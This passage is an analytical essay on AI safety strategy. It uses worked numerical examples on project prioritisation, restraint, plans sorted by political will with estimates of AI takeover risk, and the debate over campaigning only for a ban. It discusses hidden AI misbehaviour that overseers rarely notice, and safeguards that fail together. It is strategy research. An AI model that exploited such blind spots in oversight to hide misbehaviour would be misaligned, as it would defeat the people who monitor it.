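A project's value also depends on which problem profile is real. Suppose the three profiles from the first section have probabilities of 50% for easy, 30% for medium and 20% for hard. Project A raises the chance of success on the medium profile by 10 percentage points. Project B raises it by 20 points on the hard profile but lowers it by 1 point on the easy one, perhaps because it diverts staff from routine safety work.

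| Project | Easy | Medium | Hard | Overall gain with chances of 50, 30 and 20% | Overall gain with chances of 60, 30 and 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +10 | 0 | 3.0 points | 3.0 points |
| B | −1 | 0 | +20 | 3.5 points | 1.4 points |

Project B scores higher with the original chances, but A scores higher if the hard profile is half as likely. If the medium profile stays at 30%, the ranking changes when the chance of the hard profile is about 17.6%. A planner who can't decide between the two sets of chances should average them, which puts the hard profile at 15% and gives A 3 points and B 2.45.

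The framework helps to set priorities here by turning a vague disagreement about two projects into a question about one number, but nobody can measure that number precisely enough to tell 15% from 20%. The method works better when people's estimates are far apart. With the pessimistic chances of 5, 15 and 80%, B gains almost 16 points and A gains 1.5, so a pessimist doesn't need a precise estimate to prefer B.

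The same table gives a reason to study how hard the problem is. If the planner could learn the true profile before choosing, it would pick A on the medium profile and B on the hard one, for an average gain of 7 points, twice what B achieves without that knowledge. Research on difficulty might therefore be worth more than either project, provided that it produces an answer while people can still change their plans.

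### How improving one lever affects the others

The step formula is seriously limited because it lets someone change *u*, *d* or *r* while keeping the other two fixed, when in practice all three move together.

Restraint, for example, achieves little if nobody uses the extra time to improve safety. The formula counts a developer that holds back from an unsafe step as safe, but the developer will probably want to try again later. Suppose it tries three times, the step gets no safer, and each time it has a separate 20% chance of noticing the danger and holding back. The chance that it holds back all three times is only 0.8%. The overall chance of failure then rises from 24% to almost 30%, about the same as with no restraint.

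The case for saving restraint until the sweet spot depends on humans still being in control by then. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of one plan for using AI in alignment research, points out that the plan implicitly assumes a relatively low risk of catastrophe before the slowdown. If that assumption is wrong, waiting for better AI assistants makes each month of restraint more valuable but also makes it less likely that humans will still be in control to use it.

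Safety progress can make risk evaluation harder. Suppose half of all unsafe steps involve visible misbehaviour, which people notice 90% of the time, and half involve hidden misbehaviour, which they notice 10% of the time, giving the 50% average used above. If researchers eliminate the visible kind, *u* falls from 0.3 to 0.15. With *d* still at 0.5, the formula gives a 12% chance of failure, but the actual chance is 14.4% because people rarely notice the remaining problems. Eliminating the hidden kind instead would lower it to 9.6%.

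Visible problems are easier to fix, so researchers will probably fix them first. A developer that judges its progress by the number of problems fixed could then overestimate how safe its systems are. This is a reason to spend more on research into hidden misbehaviour, even if each success takes longer.

Safer technology may also encourage a developer to take more risks. Suppose Alder can choose between a small step worth 100 units to it, with a 10% chance of disaster, and a large step worth 120 units, with a 30% chance. If a disaster would leave Alder with nothing, the small step is worth 90 on average and the large one 84, so Alder takes the small step.

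Now a new technique halves the risk of both steps. The small step is worth 95 and the large one 102, so Alder switches to the large step. This raises the chance of disaster from 10% to 15%, even though each step has become safer. Alder is better off on average, but everyone who would suffer from the disaster without sharing the profits is worse off. Binder uses similar reasoning to warn that better safety techniques might not always reduce existential risk.

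Safety research can still be useful. If the technique cut the risk to a quarter of its original level, Alder would still take the large step, but with a 7.5% chance of disaster, which is lower than before. A regulator that forbade steps with a risk above 10% would also solve the problem. With the original technique, Alder would then have to stay with the small step, and the risk would fall to 5%. The same research therefore lowers the risk by 5 points with such a rule and raises it by 5 points without one.

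In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika discussed a related worry that safety work could give people a false sense of security and lead them to deploy models earlier. They replied that many companies still had no credible safety effort, but that researchers should be on guard in the future. Their reply is weaker now that the leading companies have safety teams and use those teams' results to justify releases.

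They were more concerned that safety research could speed up capabilities. A model becomes more truthful if it is more accurate, better at judging its own uncertainty, or more honest. But greater accuracy also makes it more capable in general, so a higher truthfulness score may not mean that the model is safer for its level of ability. Similarly, they saw that more accurate image recognition models tended to be better at detecting unusual inputs, though researchers could still improve detection without making the models much more capable in general.

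They therefore asked safety researchers to measure how a method affects general capabilities as well as safety. A method that raises Alder's safety range by 5 points and its capability frontier by 3 adds 2 points to its safety margin. A method that raises the safety range by 5 points but the frontier by 8 reduces the margin by 3 points, even though Alder's safety team succeeded at its task. A funder who looked only at the safety range would pay for both methods.

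Some safety researchers argue that they need to advance capabilities to study the dangers of stronger systems, which is close to Sam Bowman's reason for keeping Anthropic near the frontier. Hendrycks and Mazeika answered that researchers can work on plenty of neglected safety problems without advancing capabilities, and that others will advance them anyway. This is good advice for a university group, which can study models that companies have already built. It is less convincing for dangers that appear only in systems stronger than today's, although a company that builds such a system to study it also creates the danger.

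Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether different alignment techniques fail independently or share the same weaknesses. The answer affects any plan that relies on several safeguards. If four safeguards each fail independently 20% of the time, all four fail together 0.16% of the time. If the same conditions defeat all of them, they fail together 20% of the time, and three of them add no protection. In that case, the priority should shift from adding safeguards to finding one that works when the others fail.

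### Planning by political will

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, proposed a different way to set priorities, which sorts plans by how much political will they require. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, developed one of these plans in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario it published with Greenblatt's help in July 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* lists the alternatives that the scenario considers. The last column of the table below adds the closest match among Carlsmith's levers.

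| Plan | What happens | Closest lever |
|---|---|---|
| A | The United States and China agree to slow down | Restraint by agreement, which makes time for safety progress |
| B | The United States sabotages rival projects to gain time | Restraint imposed on others |
| C | The leading developer spends its lead on safety | Restraint by one developer |
| D | Developers race to superintelligence | Safety progress, within whatever limits the race allows |
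| S | Everyone shuts down development | Restraint alone |

In Greenblatt's Plan D, which is roughly today's world, perhaps ten people inside each company try to put safety measures in place. The CeSIA post reports his tentative estimate that the risk of AI takeover is about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A. He later raised his Plan A estimate to about 19%, and even that figure assumes a nearly ideal version of the plan.

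These are one forecaster's judgements, but they allow comparisons that Carlsmith's framework doesn't. Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A lowers the overall risk by 0.38 points with the original estimates and by 0.26 points with the revised one, so the revision cut the value of campaigning for Plan A by almost a third. If Plan D is nearly certain, a campaign that makes Plan A one point more likely was better before the revision than a technical project that lowers Plan D's risk from 45% to 44.7%, but the technical project is now slightly better.

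People can also use the sorting by political will to choose work that fits their circumstances. A safety technique that makes a model 30% more expensive to run may be valuable under Plan A, where no rival can gain by leaving it out, but companies are unlikely to adopt it under Plan D. Someone inside a company today should look for measures that a small team could introduce during a race. Tools for verifying an international agreement are worth building only if there is some chance of a plan that uses them. Carlsmith's levers don't separate these cases, because each kind of work could count as an improvement whatever the political situation.

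The head of CeSIA objects that Greenblatt's scheme treats political will as fixed, when people could try to increase it. Carlsmith's framework is better on this point because it treats restraint as something a civilization can improve, so a planner who uses it has to compare working within Plan D with trying to leave it. A planner can use the two schemes together, taking Greenblatt's estimates to work out how much an improvement in restraint would help.

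His scheme also makes it clearer that companies don't use all the safety techniques they already have, a problem that Carlsmith's levers obscure. The CeSIA post cites a rating by SaferAI in which Anthropic scores highest, at 35%. A company that adopted the best practice found anywhere in the industry would score 59%. The post also quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who thinks that about 40 fairly easy measures would remove much of the danger but has become far less hopeful that companies have the time or the will to adopt them.

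Whether such a company lacks safety progress or capability restraint depends on what it means to be "able" to build a system safely. Under Greenblatt's scheme, the company has too little political will. That diagnosis matters to a funder, who might otherwise pay for another measure that nobody adopts. It isn't a reason to stop technical research altogether, though. The CeSIA post acknowledges that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence reliably, and existing good practice may be nowhere near enough.

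AI labour could make political will a larger part of the problem. Carlsmith points out that restraint is probably harder to speed up with AI than alignment research, because it depends on the interests and decisions of people and institutions. If AI makes technical work ten times more productive but does little to help governments agree, people should eventually move towards the work that AI can't do. They can't all move yet, because somebody first has to make the AI trustworthy enough to do the technical work.

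### Should people work only for a ban?

Some advocates of restraint go further and argue that people who worry about AI should work only for an international ban, and not on technical alignment research. Carlsmith sees this view as a significant part of the debate, though he doesn't claim that it is especially common among them. He thinks Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares come fairly close to it, but notes that Yudkowsky may be less strict, since he has supported interpretability research elsewhere.

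One can reconstruct the case for working only on a ban as follows:

1. People at their present level of ability can't align a superintelligence, even with help from AI.
2. Humanity therefore survives only if a ban lasts long enough for something better, such as enhanced human researchers.
3. Technical alignment research does little to bring about such a ban, and might speed up capabilities.
4. People should therefore put all their effort into the ban.

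In a response to Plan A that Mowshowitz quotes, Soares gave a reason for the first premise. He expects humans who work with AI on alignment to converge on wrong answers. He thinks the honest conclusion would probably be that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like modern methods, but that people would be unlikely to accept this and would push ahead.

Carlsmith accepts most of the inference. He says it makes more sense to concentrate on achieving a ban lasting several decades if one is highly confident that humanity can't survive without one, but he rejects that confidence. He sees realistic scenarios, with and without much restraint, in which technical work makes a real difference. He also doubts that a ban could last for decades, and if it lasts only a few years, people will need to have made progress on alignment research in that time. Technical work can even strengthen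 the case for a ban, for instance by showing that current methods fail.

An example with invented numbers makes it easier to see where the two sides disagree. In it, both sides think that a lasting ban has a 10% chance of happening and would give humanity an 80% chance of success. Both also think that one unit of campaigning raises the chance of a ban by 1 percentage point.

| | Ban only | All three levers |
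|---|---|---|
| Chance of success without a ban | 2% | 50% |
| What one unit of technical work adds to that chance | 0.2 points | 1 point |
| Overall value of one unit of campaigning | 0.78 points | 0.30 points |
| Overall value of one unit of technical work | 0.18 points | 0.90 points |

Each side is right to prefer its own strategy, given its assumptions, but their disagreement depends more on how much technical work adds than on how likely disaster is. If someone who sees only a 2% chance of success without a ban came to believe that a unit of technical work would raise it to 3%, that work would add 0.90 points and campaigning only 0.78. Even an extreme pessimist must therefore believe that alignment work hardly improves the odds to justify working only for a ban. The calculation understates the value of technical work because it leaves out any use of that work during a ban.

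The word "only" also makes the claim much stronger. Even if campaigning is the best use of the next million dollars, it may not be the best use of every later one, because campaigners take the easiest political opportunities first. An excellent interpretability researcher may also be a poor lobbyist. To show that nobody should do technical work, advocates of a ban would have to show that even the best alignment researcher would do more good by campaigning.

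A second argument for working on several levers is that each route depends on many things going right. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans*, a forum post, lists eight conditions for Google's safety plan of April 2025 and says the whole plan fails if any of them does. If each condition had an independent 90% chance of holding, all eight would hold about 43% of the time. For a ban to succeed, governments have to agree to it, catch cheating, keep the agreement in force and eventually find a way out of it. If each of those four steps had an independent 60% chance, the ban would succeed about 13% of the time. A civilization that tried for the ban and fell back on the technical plan if the ban failed would succeed about half the time.

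Someone who accepts the first premise of the case for a ban won't be persuaded by this, because they put the technical plan's chance of success close to zero, and a fallback then adds almost nothing. Others should still treat the one-half figure as a best case, because a reckless industry and a weak government could ruin both plans at once. Dung and Mai ask whether safeguards would fail together, and the same question applies to strategies.

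The two sides disagree less in practice than their positions suggest. Soares called Plan A the best concrete vision of a good future he had seen. He doubts it would work as written, but thinks it could produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S, a full shutdown, which he believes has a chance. Plan A's supporters sympathise with a shutdown but expect it to be unstable and hard to win support for. Someone on either side could therefore support better monitoring of data centres, research that exposes alignment failures, and talks between the United States and China.

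They would still disagree about what to do once an agreement existed. Under Plan A, both countries would keep raising a shared limit on capabilities, partly because its supporters expect the agreement to collapse if it goes on too long. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander (2026) mentions the nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia, which held for a few decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which he says barely lasted two years. If agreements usually last about as long as the Iran deal, a shutdown would end before anyone could enhance human researchers. If they can last forty years, there is much less reason to hurry towards stronger AI.

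Evidence from alignment research could also change people's minds. If AI systems solved conceptual problems in ways that human experts could check, and the solutions then worked in stronger models, the first premise of the case for a ban would become much harder to defend. If their solutions repeatedly convinced experts and then failed in stronger models, Carlsmith would have less reason to expect technical work to help. Both sides therefore have reason to want such tests, as long as researchers run them on systems too weak to cause a catastrophe when a solution fails.
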